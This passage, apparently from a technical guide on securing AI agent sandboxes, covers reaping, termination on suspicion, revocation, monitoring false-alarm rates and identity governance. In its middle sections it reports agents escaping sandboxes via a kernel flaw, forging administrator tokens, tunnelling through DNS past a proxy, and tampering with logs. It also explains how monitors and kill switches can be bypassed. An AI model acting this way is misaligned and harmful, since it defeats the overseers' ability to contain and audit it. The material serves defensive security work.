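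Some tasks never close. IronClaw, for example, treats a job marked "stuck" as active and keeps its container for as long as the job has that status. A fixed maximum lifetime ends such containers, and it also limits how long an attacker can use a compromised agent that has a real task. 2i2c, an organisation that runs JupyterHub for others, gives an example configuration that checks every five minutes, ends servers after 30 idle minutes, and allows none to run for more than 12 hours. The Littlest JupyterHub, a small version for a single machine, has no maximum by default, and its *Culling idle notebook servers* documentation notes that an active server can therefore run indefinitely. Twelve hours is still a long time for an attacker, so a compromised agent that stays busy needs to be terminated on suspicion instead.

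### Agents that only look idle

Suppose the coding agent asks for approval at 5 p.m. and the engineer reads the request the next morning. A 30-minute idle limit would end the container and, if nobody had saved the request, lose the work. Exempting the container from the limit would leave its credentials and data exposed all night. IronClaw in effect grants this exemption, because a job marked "submitted" stays active until someone accepts or cancels it, or it fails.

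The agent needs no credentials while it waits, so the shop can save the transcript and the exact request outside the container, end the container, and start a new one after the engineer approves. Starting a new pod takes about a second, according to Kubernetes. That delay may be annoying in a conversation, but it hardly matters after an overnight wait. Google Cloud describes agents as increasingly idle while they wait for people, events or triggers, so such waits may become normal.

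An idle timeout may stop a long computation, such as a three-hour test during which the agent makes no tool calls. Whether it does depends on what counts as activity. Novita AI's *Sandbox idle timeout* stops or pauses a sandbox that has no active connections. The company's older rule, described in *Sandbox legacy idle timeout*, counts operations such as running commands or changing files as activity, but by default it ends even an active sandbox after an hour. Under the older rule, the test might not count as idle, but the one-hour limit would still stop it.

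The host can measure a container's processor use from outside, which would show that the test is running. A compromised agent can also keep the processor busy, so the register should also state how long the task may take. TanStack's limit starts when the user disconnects and runs whether or not the agent is working, so a short limit cancels real work. TanStack recommends basing the limit on the time within which 99 percent of tasks finish. For an agent that can run for 20 minutes, it considers 30 minutes tight and an hour safe.

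A notebook's kernel, the process that runs its code, also becomes idle when a computation finishes, and ending it then erases any results that exist only in memory. 2i2c shows how to turn off the idle limit on kernels to keep those results. For an agent, it is safer to write results to storage as they appear, so that no idle process has to keep running with live credentials.

Some platforms pause an idle session instead of ending it. Alibaba Cloud's *Pause and resume an Agent Sandbox* describes how a session pauses automatically after an idle timeout and later resumes with its context fully restored. A paused process can't do anything, but if the platform saves the session's memory, resuming the session also restores any injected text, loaded keys or malicious process in it. E2B's *Auto-resume* resumes a paused sandbox when it receives activity, so anyone who can send it a request may be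 able to restart an intruder's process.

Agent Sandbox's suspension is safer in this respect because it ends the pod and all its processes. It keeps only the sandbox's definition and volumes, and creates a new pod from the current template on resumption. Files the attacker planted on a volume remain. Agent Sandbox's *Overview* lists deeper hibernation and automatic resumption on a network connection among the project's aims, and these features could bring back some of the same risks. Alibaba Cloud lets an operator choose what survives a pause. The example in its *Sandbox CRD field reference* keeps the file system and sets a date for deleting the sandbox. A paused session needs such a date because the idle timeout that paused it won't delete it.

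### What reaping leaves behind

By default, Agent Sandbox keeps a sandbox's definition and volumes after the shutdown time, so the copied repository, the test data and any keys the agent wrote to a volume remain after the container is gone. An operator can choose a policy that deletes the definition along with the volumes created for it. The shop would first have to save any files it wants. It would also have to check them before giving them to another agent, because an instruction planted in the agent's notes can survive in a backup.

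An agent can also arrange for work to continue after it ends. If the coding agent has added a nightly job to the build system, that job will start in a new container under the build system's identity. The reaper may find no orphan, because a scheduled job looks like a legitimate task. Ending the pod also doesn't close the agent's change requests or delete a virtual machine the agent ordered from a cloud provider.

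The shop can find many of these leftovers if its tool servers attach the run's number to everything they create for the agent. The servers have to do this because a compromised agent could omit the number. A second sweep could then search for resources whose run has ended. This method misses anything the agent creates without using the tool servers, such as an access key made with a token it found in a file. That key would still work after the reaper had removed the pod and its volumes.

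## Ending suspicious containers automatically

A reaper ends a container because its task is over, which the shop can check in its register. When the shop ends a container on suspicion, it may be wrong and stop useful work. Suppose the coding agent is halfway through the refund fix when a process in its container tries to read a file of credentials. An attacker may be looking for keys, or a badly written test may have opened the wrong folder. The shop has to act before anybody knows which, because copying a key takes seconds. It can't rely on an idle timeout, which never ends an agent that stays busy.

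### Signals and their sources

The shop needs signals from places the agent can't edit, such as the host's kernel, the API server's log and the gateway's log.

Tetragon and Falco are open-source programs that monitor the Linux kernel through eBPF, a feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. Podala Narasimha gives a Tetragon rule for the sandboxes in which agents run generated code. Those sandboxes should hold no service-account token, so Tetragon kills any process that opens a file in the folders where Kubernetes and Amazon's cloud normally put tokens. Falco comes with a broad set of rules for detecting unexpected shells, network connections and file writes, but a person or another program has to act on its alerts.

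How useful a signal is depends on the workload. A process in a sandbox that needs no token has little reason to open one, but the coding agent opens a shell for every test, so an alert about shells would be useless there. Even the token rule can kill the wrong process. The kernel reaches the step that Tetragon checks only if the file exists, so the rule matters only where somebody has mounted a token by mistake, and there it would also kill a process in which a harmless library reads the token at startup. The rule may also miss real cases, because Podala Narasimha's sample sandbox runs under gVisor, and a program on the host can't observe gVisor's separate kernel in the usual way. A team that copies both samples should test whether the rule ever fires.

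The API server's log shows what each agent normally does, so a new action, a new namespace or an abnormal rate of calls can raise an alert. The gateway's log shows refused calls, and Podala Narasimha considers a burst of them a strong sign that somebody is trying to inject instructions. Identity-related calls also deserve attention. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a monitoring tool picked up unusual calls of this kind from the roles of Artifactory, the server that supplied the agents with software packages. The resulting alert, on 19 July, led OpenAI to its own agents.

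An agent that copies customers' orders into a change request would trigger none of these alerts, because it makes only permitted calls. To catch it, a person or another model has to check what the agent is doing against its task.

### From a killed process to a halted class

The shop can respond to an alert in several ways, and a mistake costs more as the response gets broader.

| Response | What it stops | What can continue | Cost of a false alarm |
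|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a process | One program in the container | The agent, which can try another way | One failed command |
| Cut the network | The container's connections | Code in the container, and copied tokens used elsewhere | A stalled task |
| Revoke the identity | Access to services that check it | Code in the container, and routes that need no credential | A failed task, until somebody restores access |
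| End the container | Everything running in it | Copied credentials and outside effects | Any unsaved work |
| Halt a class of workloads | Every run of one agent or task type | Other agents and tasks | All the work of that type |

When a signal is weak, it makes sense to respond with something the shop can undo. For long sessions with its models, OpenAI uses a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. Podala Narasimha proposes a circuit breaker that stops an agent after repeated refusals or repeated failed repairs of the same object, then hands the problem to a person. Nobody has to decide whether an attacker is involved, because an agent that keeps restarting the wrong program does damage either way.

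Stopping a whole class of runs at once is useful when the same problem affects many of them. If a malicious bug report has reached every coding agent, ending them one by one leaves the others running in the meantime. But the operator has to find them all first. On 20 July OpenAI stopped its active runs of ExploitGym, the test its agents had been taking, and blocked new ones. The company reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using the internal model family involved, but it found and shut down another saved version on 29 July.

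### The order of a shutdown

When the evidence justifies ending a container, the shop should take five steps in this order:

1. Revoke the agent's permissions and close its sessions at the gateway. This also stops an attacker who has copied a token to another machine, where nothing the shop does to the container has any effect.
2. Isolate the container from the network, to close routes that need no credential.
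3. Preserve the container's files and memory, which disappear with it.
4. Terminate the container.
5. Keep Kubernetes from starting a replacement, which might resume the same task and read the same planted text.

In Kubernetes, deleting the pod would revoke its token but also destroy the evidence, so the shop has to remove permissions from the pod's service account instead. This also cuts off any other run under that account. Isolation can also be incomplete at first, because Kubernetes doesn't require the network software to apply a new rule to connections that are already open.

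The last two steps have to happen almost together because Kubernetes immediately replaces a deleted pod. Setting the deployment to zero copies ends the pod and prevents its replacement in one action.

Podala Narasimha's kill switch revokes the identity, scales the agent to zero, applies a network quarantine and ends the gateway sessions. He sensibly wants operators to rehearse it as a single action, but he includes no step for saving evidence. Following his steps in order would also delete the pod before isolating it.

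OpenAI's response in July shows how preserving evidence can help an investigation. Its agents had stored files in a stranger's account at an outside service. Responders preserved those files and found Hugging Face credentials among them on 20 July. When they contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in, the two companies learned that they were probably investigating the same incident. If the responders had deleted the files, they might have taken longer to connect the two investigations.

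The shop should protect any copy of the container's memory, because it can hold keys and customers' orders. It should also keep the transcript and the tool log where the agent can't change them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, though none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

Saving evidence before termination is safe only if isolation works. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used a kernel flaw to gain full control of the machine under their container. Such an attacker may be able to remove network rules that the machine itself enforces. The shop should then cut the whole machine's network connection from outside the machine or, if it can't, shut the machine down and accept the loss of evidence.

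### Revocation against termination

Podala Narasimha writes that revoking the agent's identity is "sufficient to stop it even if its pod persists". If he is right, the shop could skip termination. Revocation is fast, leaves the evidence in place and is easy to reverse after a false alarm.

His claim assumes complete mediation, and it follows from that assumption. In his design, every action leaves the agent's process through the gateway or the API server, which check who is calling. An agent without a valid identity could still compute, but it couldn't read an order or change a deployment.

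His own sample configuration doesn't quite meet it. Its egress rules let the agent bypass the gateway to reach the model provider, using a cloud credential that can outlast the identity behind it. They also let the agent look up any name in DNS, the system that translates names such as shop.example into network addresses, and these lookups need no credential. If the cluster's name server forwards lookups to the internet, an attacker who owns a domain can extract data by having the agent look up names under that domain that contain pieces of the data.

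An OpenAI agent used this kind of route on 20 September 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes a training run that was not supposed to have live internet access. After a proxy blocked a direct request to a public chatbot, the agent found that the environment's name server could reach the internet, and used a public domain service to forward questions to a chatbot. After its early attempts failed, it raised its script's waiting time from 6 to 19 seconds, received the answer that Paris is the capital of France, and sent 18 more questions the same way. Revoking the agent's identity wouldn't have closed that route, because the name server didn't require one.

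Revocation also fails if the attacker can issue new credentials. On 19 July, other OpenAI agents found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. They used it to create an administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. If the responders had revoked that token, the agents could have made another. In such a case the shop has to replace the signing key, which invalidates every token signed with it, including those of harmless agents.

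A compromised agent may also hold a credential issued to someone else, like the one Cursor found before it deleted PocketOS's database. Revoking the agent's own identity doesn't disable that credential. Code in the container can also damage files on a shared volume without calling any service.

We therefore think that revocation should come first, and that the shop should also end the container unless it has confirmed by testing that no other route exists.

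### Fifty-six wrong terminations for each correct one

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent containers a day and one of them is compromised. Its detector catches 90 percent of compromised runs and raises a false alarm on 0.5 percent of harmless ones. If every alarm ends a container, the expected numbers each day are:

Correct terminations: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

Wrong terminations: 9,999 × 0.005 ≈ 50

There are about 56 wrong terminations for each correct one, so only 1.8 percent of alarms are right. The detector correctly classifies 99.5 percent of harmless runs, but there are so many of these runs that its mistakes far outnumber the single real case. These rates are invented for illustration, and a real company would have to measure its own.

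| Change | Correct per day | Wrong per day | Wrong for each correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 50 | 56 |
| Detector catches every compromised run | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| False alarms fall to 0.05% | 0.9 | 5 | 5.6 |
| A second check has to confirm each alarm | 0.81 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| One attack compromises 100 runs | 90 | 49.5 | 0.55 |

Reducing false alarms changes the ratio much more than catching more attacks, which barely changes it. The fourth row assumes that the second check confirms 90 percent of real cases and 5 percent of false alarms, and that the two checks make independent mistakes. With the second check, the company misses 19 percent of compromised runs instead of 10 percent. The second check helps much less if both checks react to the same harmless behaviour, such as a large test that opens many files.

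The rates also have to apply to whole runs rather than single checks. A detector that checks a long run 100 times, with a 0.5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, would wrongly end about 39 percent of harmless runs if the errors were independent.

With 56 wrong terminations for every correct one, automatic termination is worthwhile if the harm it prevents in a real case is more than 56 times the harm done by a wrong termination. Suppose the coding agent saves its work every few minutes and a restart wastes ten minutes of computing. The 50 wrong terminations a day would then waste a little over eight hours of computing across 10,000 runs, which seems minor compared with the theft of customers' orders. But if an engineer had to spend ten minutes on each alarm, reviewing them would be a full-time job. Ending a training run that has lost its saved progress could do far more harm, so pausing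 it is the better response.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI's four-layer system of checks. First, small classifiers look for patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms, and also sends on a random 5 percent of the activity they pass to catch what they miss. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool calls, and an investigating agent reconstructs suspicious cases from the full record. Frontier training runs and internal coding sessions skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewing model.

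A tripwire can reduce false alarms with less effort. The shop could leave a fake database password in the agent's container and raise an alarm if anyone tries to log in with it. No task needs the password, so a login attempt is much stronger evidence than an odd file access. OpenAI lists deception-based tripwires among the detection methods it is adding.

The base rate also changes when somebody triggers alarms on purpose. To disrupt the shop, a stranger could file a bug report that tells the agent to read forbidden files. The agent obeys, the monitor ends its container, and the shop starts a new one, whose agent reads the same report. This stops work on bugs even though the stranger has stolen nothing. If the shop halted every coding agent after ten alarms, one report could stop them all.

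The shop can set aside any input that several terminated runs had in common and retry the task without it. It can also limit how many containers the monitor may end in an hour without a person's approval. But a burst of alarms may mean that one attack has reached many agents, as in the table's last row, in which case the shop would want to stop them quickly. The shop could pause the remaining agents once the monitor reaches the limit and end them only after a person has reviewed them.

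### OpenAI's rules and what followed

OpenAI announced new shutdown rules in August 2026, after its agents' intrusions and the warnings it had missed in June and July. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports a stricter version of this rule, which requires an immediate pause of the training run or evaluation.

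The rule sets in advance what happens when staff are unsure. Without it, a responder who suspects a false alarm has a reason to let an expensive run continue while checking. The rule still allows up to an hour between detecting suspicious activity and pausing, which is a long time when an agent can copy a key in seconds.

In the technical report, published later that month, OpenAI added that it was building tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or evaluation task. It was also working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if the people it paged didn't respond within "a short period of time", though it didn't say how short.

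The September incident was an early test of the rules, and OpenAI failed it. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The August rule would have required a pause about half an hour after that, but the run continued until somebody stopped it by hand, about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the failure to stop the run automatically led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

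Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS, and that the monitoring system had rated some of them as less severe than it should have. In some cases, the agent's failure to get the information it was looking for had counted as a sign that it hadn't got out, although its requests had already left the sandbox. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for a second time. Training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

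On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system it had already deployed across its research infrastructure. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains the procedure. A research job registers with Control Room, receives an ID and attaches it to every request it sends to a model. Before answering, the inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. A person or a monitoring system can stop a job by having Control Room mark its ID as stopped. The engine then rejects the job's next request.

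OpenAI put the check in the engine because its researchers write and constantly change the code of their own jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI considers such code unsuitable for critical protections, whereas the engines share a small number of uniform code paths. Shutting down a job therefore doesn't depend on the job's own code. The check works only if a stopped job can't register again under a new ID or use another job's ID.

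Control Room revokes a job's access to the model and leaves the job's code running. The agent can't choose another action without the model, but a script it has already started can keep copying files. OpenAI would still have to isolate and end the container to stop that script.

A stop takes up to 35 seconds, because the engines store recent permissions for a short time to cope with the number of requests. Comparing this with the two and a half hours in September is misleading. As CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, the 35 seconds begin only when the instruction reaches Control Room, and part of the trouble in September was that people were unsure whether to give one. The monitors' power to order a stop themselves addresses that problem more directly. ETV Bharat's account covers stopping a single job but doesn't mention a stop after an unanswered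 page, or one for a whole type of agent, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has carried out those two plans from August.

If Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests until it works again. The Insider reports that this already applied to research on frontier models in November and that OpenAI was extending it to other work. An attacker who disabled Control Room would therefore stop the models, but could also halt all of that research at once.

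OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the replay, and the test didn't measure how often the monitor raises false alarms on ordinary runs. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often Control Room has ended jobs or how many of those terminations followed false alarms.

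## Who owns, reviews and retires agent identities

The shop can give its coding agent an identity, narrow permissions and a reaper, and still lose track of what the agent is allowed to do. The engineer who asked for the agent changes jobs, a colleague adds a permission during an urgent repair, and two years later nobody can explain why the agent reads payment logs. The technical controls enforce people's decisions, even those that no longer make sense.

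### The register

A register lists every machine identity and the facts needed to assess it. The coding agent's entry would contain its SPIFFE ID, a named owner and deputy, its purpose, each permission and who approved it, an expiry date, and a status such as active, suspended or retired.

The purpose has to be specific enough to rule out some requests. "Software development" would justify almost any request, while "find and fix faults in the order service" makes a request for payroll data look odd. The expiry date applies to the entry, not to the tokens, so the agent may receive a new token every hour for six months, but after that somebody has to renew the entry.

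A person should own each agent identity. Surace, quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's coverage of government guidance on agents, says somebody needs to approve what an agent can do, which systems it can access and what risks it may take. In the shop, the head of the order team could do this.

ABT Labs, a small practitioner site, proposes that an agent without a register entry should get no credentials. The shop can enforce this by generating its SPIRE entries and Kubernetes accounts from the register. The rule wouldn't cover a key that someone creates by hand at an outside service, as PocketOS did. It would also miss agents that engineers run on their own laptops under their own accounts. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, says such local agents make a central identity repository hard to maintain.

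### From request to retirement

| Step | Who decides | What the shop records |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The head of the order team agrees to own the agent | Owner, deputy, purpose, expiry date |
| Individual permissions | Whoever is responsible for the data or system concerned | Each permission, its approver and the reason |
| Combined permissions | A security engineer | Accepted risks and any conditions |
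| Creation of the identity | Nobody; software follows the approved entry | Time and version of the entry |
| Each run | The engineer who starts it, within the approved limits | Run number and user, in the audit log |
| Added permission | The same people who approve a new agent | The change and its own expiry date |
| Review | The owner proposes, and someone outside the team confirms | Permissions kept and withdrawn |
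| Retirement | The owner, or the expiry date if nobody renews | What the shop removed, and when |

The owner's team benefits from access to the orders, so she doesn't approve it. The security engineer looks for combinations of access that no single approver would notice, such as those that let the coding agent reach other servers through the build system.

If the owner leaves, the deputy takes over. If neither is available, or if the identity's entry expires, the shop should suspend the identity until somebody accepts responsibility for it. Suspension may interrupt useful work, but the shop can reverse it in minutes. If nobody has complained after a month, the shop can delete the identity.

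To retire an agent's account in Kubernetes, the shop has to delete both the account and the bindings that connect it to roles. Bindings refer to accounts by name, so if an administrator deletes the coding agent's account but leaves its binding, any later account with the same name in the same namespace gets the old permissions. The shop also has to delete the SPIRE entry, the cloud role and any keys that a broker holds for the agent. Booth and colleagues suggest SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems, as one way to update and revoke agents' identities. The register should keep the retired entry so that investigators can still interpret old logs.

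### Reviewing identities that last twenty minutes

In a typical access review, a manager gets a list of accounts every few months and confirms or withdraws each one's permissions. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on non-human identities, points out that this assumes access stays stable long enough for someone to observe and recertify it.

Suppose the shop gives every run of the coding agent its own identity and starts 400 runs a day, each lasting 20 minutes. It creates 36,000 identities in 90 days, but only about six exist at a time (400 × 20 ÷ 1,440). A manager who reviews the live identities therefore sees almost none of those that had access during the quarter. Withdrawing those six would achieve little, because they are about to expire and the shop will create more with the same permissions.

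The shop can instead review the template behind all 36,000 identities and the rules for issuing them. The template sets the maximum permissions, the lifetime, the selectors a container must match and who may start a run. The reviewer also needs a summary of actual use, including permissions no run used, exceptions engineers approved and runs that reached their maximum lifetime. Each change to the template should trigger its own review, because a mistake in the template affects every later run.

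A template shows what runs may do but doesn't record their actions. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) warns that individually authorised steps can add up to an outcome that no authorisation decision considered. The shop should therefore also read some complete runs. A random sample finds common problems more reliably than rare ones. If one run in 100 misuses its access, a sample of 20 has only an 18 percent chance of including such a run, and the shop would need to read about 300 for a 95 percent chance.

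### Orphaned identities and the SANS survey

An orphaned identity is one that still works but has no owner or no remaining purpose. It can outlast its container by years, so a reaper won't find it. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. The shop can look for orphans by comparing the register with the accounts and keys each issuer lists, and checking when each account or key was last used. An unused key may belong to a yearly job, which is another reason to suspend it before deleting it.

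A survey by SANS Institute, a security training organisation, gives some idea of how long companies leave credentials unchanged. SANS's webcast page says the data come from ["hundreds of organizations"], and Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* puts the sample at over 500 security professionals. *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (SANS Institute, 2026) reports that 85 percent of respondents were in the United States. *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) says sponsors had no role in the design or analysis. Neither of these SANS summaries includes the survey questions.

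Taken together, the published figures are less dramatic than the press's widely repeated claim that 92 percent of organisations fail to rotate machine credentials (replace them with new ones) every 90 days.

| Share of machine credentials rotated every 90 days | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| More than 75 percent | 8% |
| From half to 75 percent | About 18% (the remainder) |
| Fewer than half | 59% |
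| Don't know | 15% |

The 92 percent figure covers every organisation outside the first row. SANS Institute describes this group as failing to rotate "the majority" of their credentials, but the organisations in the second row rotate at least half. SC Media's *Survey* shortens the claim further, to 92 percent failing to rotate machine credentials. A more accurate summary is that 59 percent rotate fewer than half and another 15 percent don't know. The calculation assumes the four groups don't overlap. If the 59 percent already includes those who don't know, the second row rises to 33 percent and the 92 percent claim is even less accurate.

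These figures cover service accounts and API keys of every kind, so they don't show how companies treat agents in particular. SANS also found that 73 percent use "agentic AI or automations" that need credentials, a category that could include an ordinary scheduled script. SC Media's account of this finding mentions only AI agents. No single safeguard, such as approvals, audit trails or sandboxing, was in use at more than 40 percent of organisations.

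Companies leave old keys in place partly because they fear that changing them will break something, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A register that lists every program using each key would reduce that risk. For agents, though, replacing fixed keys with tokens that last an hour improves security far more than rotating the keys every 90 days.

### Attributing an action

Suppose someone finds customers' orders in a change request that the coding agent wrote three months earlier. The pod and its credentials no longer exist, so the investigation depends on the logs. According to an Internet-Draft hosted by the IETF, current protocols can't establish which agent performed an action, whether it had authorisation, or whether others can independently verify the evidence.

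The gateway could write a record like this for each tool call:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-09T14:12:08Z",
  "run": "coding-48213",
  "agent": "spiffe://shop.example/agents/coding",
  "user": "engineer@shop.example",
  "template": "coding-v17",
  "action": "change_request.open",
  "decision": "allowed",
  "approval": "A-2291"
}
```

The run number connects this record to the logs of the database and the build system. The template version shows which permissions applied that day, and the approval number identifies the approver and the exact call she approved. A tool server that accesses the code host with one fixed key has to record the run number itself.

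The agent must not be able to write to this log, but an administrator might alter it. To make changes detectable, each record can include a hash, or fingerprint, of the record before it. If someone alters a record, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. An administrator could still recalculate the later hashes to hide the change, so the shop should regularly send the latest hash to an account that the log's administrators don't control.

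Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log both their actions and their intent in a tamper-proof way. The gateway can record actions, but a statement of intent has to come from the model. If an attacker controls the model, that statement may be false, and a tamper-proof log would still record it. To trace an injected instruction, the shop should also log which documents the agent had read. Booth and colleagues list tracking the sources of prompts and data as a possible subject for the project.

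An approval number shows that someone clicked "allow" but doesn't show whether she understood the request. NIST also describes a problem with elicitation, a Model Context Protocol feature for asking users for more information during a task. A compromised agent could use it to ask the engineer for her password. If she gave it, the agent could log in as her, and the logs would attribute its actions to her alone.

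### Who governs the issuer and the reaper

The systems that control agents have more power than the agents do. Anyone who can change the coding agent's bindings can give it new permissions, so the agent itself must not be able to change them. Kubernetes provides some protection by preventing an account from granting permissions it lacks, unless an administrator has given the account a special right to do so.

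The coding agent may have an easier route, because its job is to open change requests. If the shop keeps its access policies in the same repository as the order service, an injected agent could add a wider role for itself to a long change request, where the reviewer might miss it. The policies belong in a separate repository that the agent can't write to, and whoever is responsible for the data should have to approve changes there. The build system must never apply a policy before someone has approved it.

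A SPIRE server can issue any identity in its trust domain, so an attacker who can add registration entries can impersonate any agent. An organization can allow only one program to add entries, and only from files that two people have approved. It can also use separate trust domains for testing and production, so that a compromised test server can't issue identities that production systems accept. The signing key should stay in hardware that never releases it, though an attacker who controls the server may still be able to make the hardware sign false certificates.

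The reaper needs much less power. If it only deletes standalone pods, this Kubernetes role is enough:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: agent-reaper
  namespace: agents
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "delete"]
```

With this role, the reaper can't create pods, run commands in them, read stored secrets or access other namespaces. It also can't delete a collection of pods in one request, which requires a separate permission. The role can't limit deletion to pods with a certain label, but an admission rule can check the label before allowing each deletion. An attacker who took over the reaper could still end every agent's work one pod at a time, so the reaper needs an hourly limit like the monitor's.

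A reaper that controls Docker directly is more dangerous. Access to Docker's control socket usually gives it full control of the host, because it can start a container with access to all the host's files. The shop can put a filtering proxy in front of the socket so that the reaper can only list, stop and remove containers.

The program that cuts off suspicious agents can similarly be allowed to delete bindings but not create or edit them, so that it can withdraw permissions without being able to grant any. A person then has to restore an agent's access after a false alarm.

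The chain of supervision has to end with people. The shop can require two people for any change to the issuer and have someone outside the platform team review the logs. In October, NIST and two other US agencies issued voluntary guidance, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. It recommends independent external auditors and a risk assessment that leadership must accept before work starts, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

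### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST published its concept paper on 5 February 2026 and accepted comments until 2 April. Booth and colleagues ask, for example, what information an agent's identity should include, whether that information should be fixed or change with each task, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. They also ask whether policies can adapt when an agent gains new tools, and whether a user may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources. The proposed project covers agents inside companies and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

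IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes the paper as "detailing best practices", but the paper mainly asks questions and lists standards that might help. In April, *AI Identity* classed the paper as conceptually sound but lacking implementation guidance. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST held a separate consultation on securing agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that many respondents wanted each agent to have its own verifiable credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed.

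NIST's next substantial step was *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a set of ten principles published on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that every agent should have a distinct identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. The agent's permissions should be separate from what it decides to try, and its actions should go into a log it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans laboratory demonstrations and a practice guide with example systems.

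ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that more than 400 participants at a NIST workshop in May discussed stronger governance of the accounts and permissions agents use. It also reports that credential revocation was among the areas needing more attention.

### The Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy

Kurtz and Krawiecka propose a broader framework, the Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy. Its six domains cover identity life cycles, authentication, access, accountability, supply chains, and compliance with the laws of different countries. They also provide a list of 37 risks and a four-phase plan for implementing the framework. The shop's register and retirement steps would belong to the life-cycle domain, and a check on its model supplier would belong to the supply-chain domain.

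The paper reports no trial of the framework in an organisation. It supports its list of risks with documented incidents, surveys and threat reports, which can show that a risk exists but not that the proposed controls reduce it. Some of the incidents are also poor examples of the risks. Kurtz and Krawiecka attribute losses of $5.4 billion to $10 billion in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage to "a single ungoverned automated agent", but the outage came from a faulty update to security software. Testing the update more thoroughly or releasing it gradually would have addressed the cause more directly than identity governance.

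A company could test the framework by introducing it in some divisions before others. It could then compare the divisions on how many identities lack an owner, how long staff take to withdraw access, and how much penetration testers can reach from one compromised agent.

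## What a compromised agent can still reach

The shop's coding agent now has its own identity, narrow permissions, a reaper and an entry in the register. To find out what an attacker could still do with the agent, the shop has to trace each permission to the systems it reaches.

### Reach as a graph

The shop can work out an agent's reach by drawing a graph in which every identity and every system is a node. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first can use the second or obtain a credential for it. The agent's reach is every node an attacker can get to by following arrows from the agent.

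To calculate the agent's reach, the shop starts with the agent, adds every node it has an arrow to, then every node those nodes have arrows to, and so on until a round adds nothing new. The coding agent has arrows to the code host and the order database, the two systems listed in its permissions. Later rounds add the build system and then the servers where the shop tests new versions, by the route described earlier, bringing the total to four systems.

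A list of permissions leaves out some of the ways a compromised agent can get from one system to another. Finding them requires knowing which credentials each system stores and which it will issue on request.

The result is also a minimum, because a flaw in a program can add an arrow that nobody has drawn. The shop can allow for this by repeating the calculation for each system that agents send input to, as if the attacker already controlled it. This can show, before anybody finds a flaw, whether control of the code host would also open the payroll system.

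### Twenty agents and twelve data stores

Suppose twenty agents share one key that opens all twelve of a company's data stores. An attacker who takes over any one agent can reach all twelve. If the company gives each agent its own identity, with access only to the two stores its work requires, the attacker can reach only those two.

Every agent can also send jobs to a reporting service, which runs them under its own account. That account can read all twelve stores. An arrow now leads from each agent to the service and from the service to every store, so each agent can again reach all twelve. The agents' own permissions are unchanged, so a review of the twenty identities would still find that each has access to two stores.

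| Arrangement | Stores one agent reaches | Agent–store pairs for all twenty |
|---|---|---|
| One shared key | 12 | 240 |
| Separate identities | 2 | 40 |
| Separate identities, and a shared service that can read everything | 12 | 240 |
| The same, but the service can read only three stores | 3 to 5 | 60 to 100 |
| The same, but the service uses each caller's permissions | 2 | 40 |
| A shared service with no permissions, where agents leave each other credentials | Up to 12 | Up to 240 |

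The fourth row gives a range because an agent's own two stores may be among the service's three. In the fifth row, the service passes on a delegated token instead of using its own account. This removes the extra reach as long as nobody takes over the service itself.

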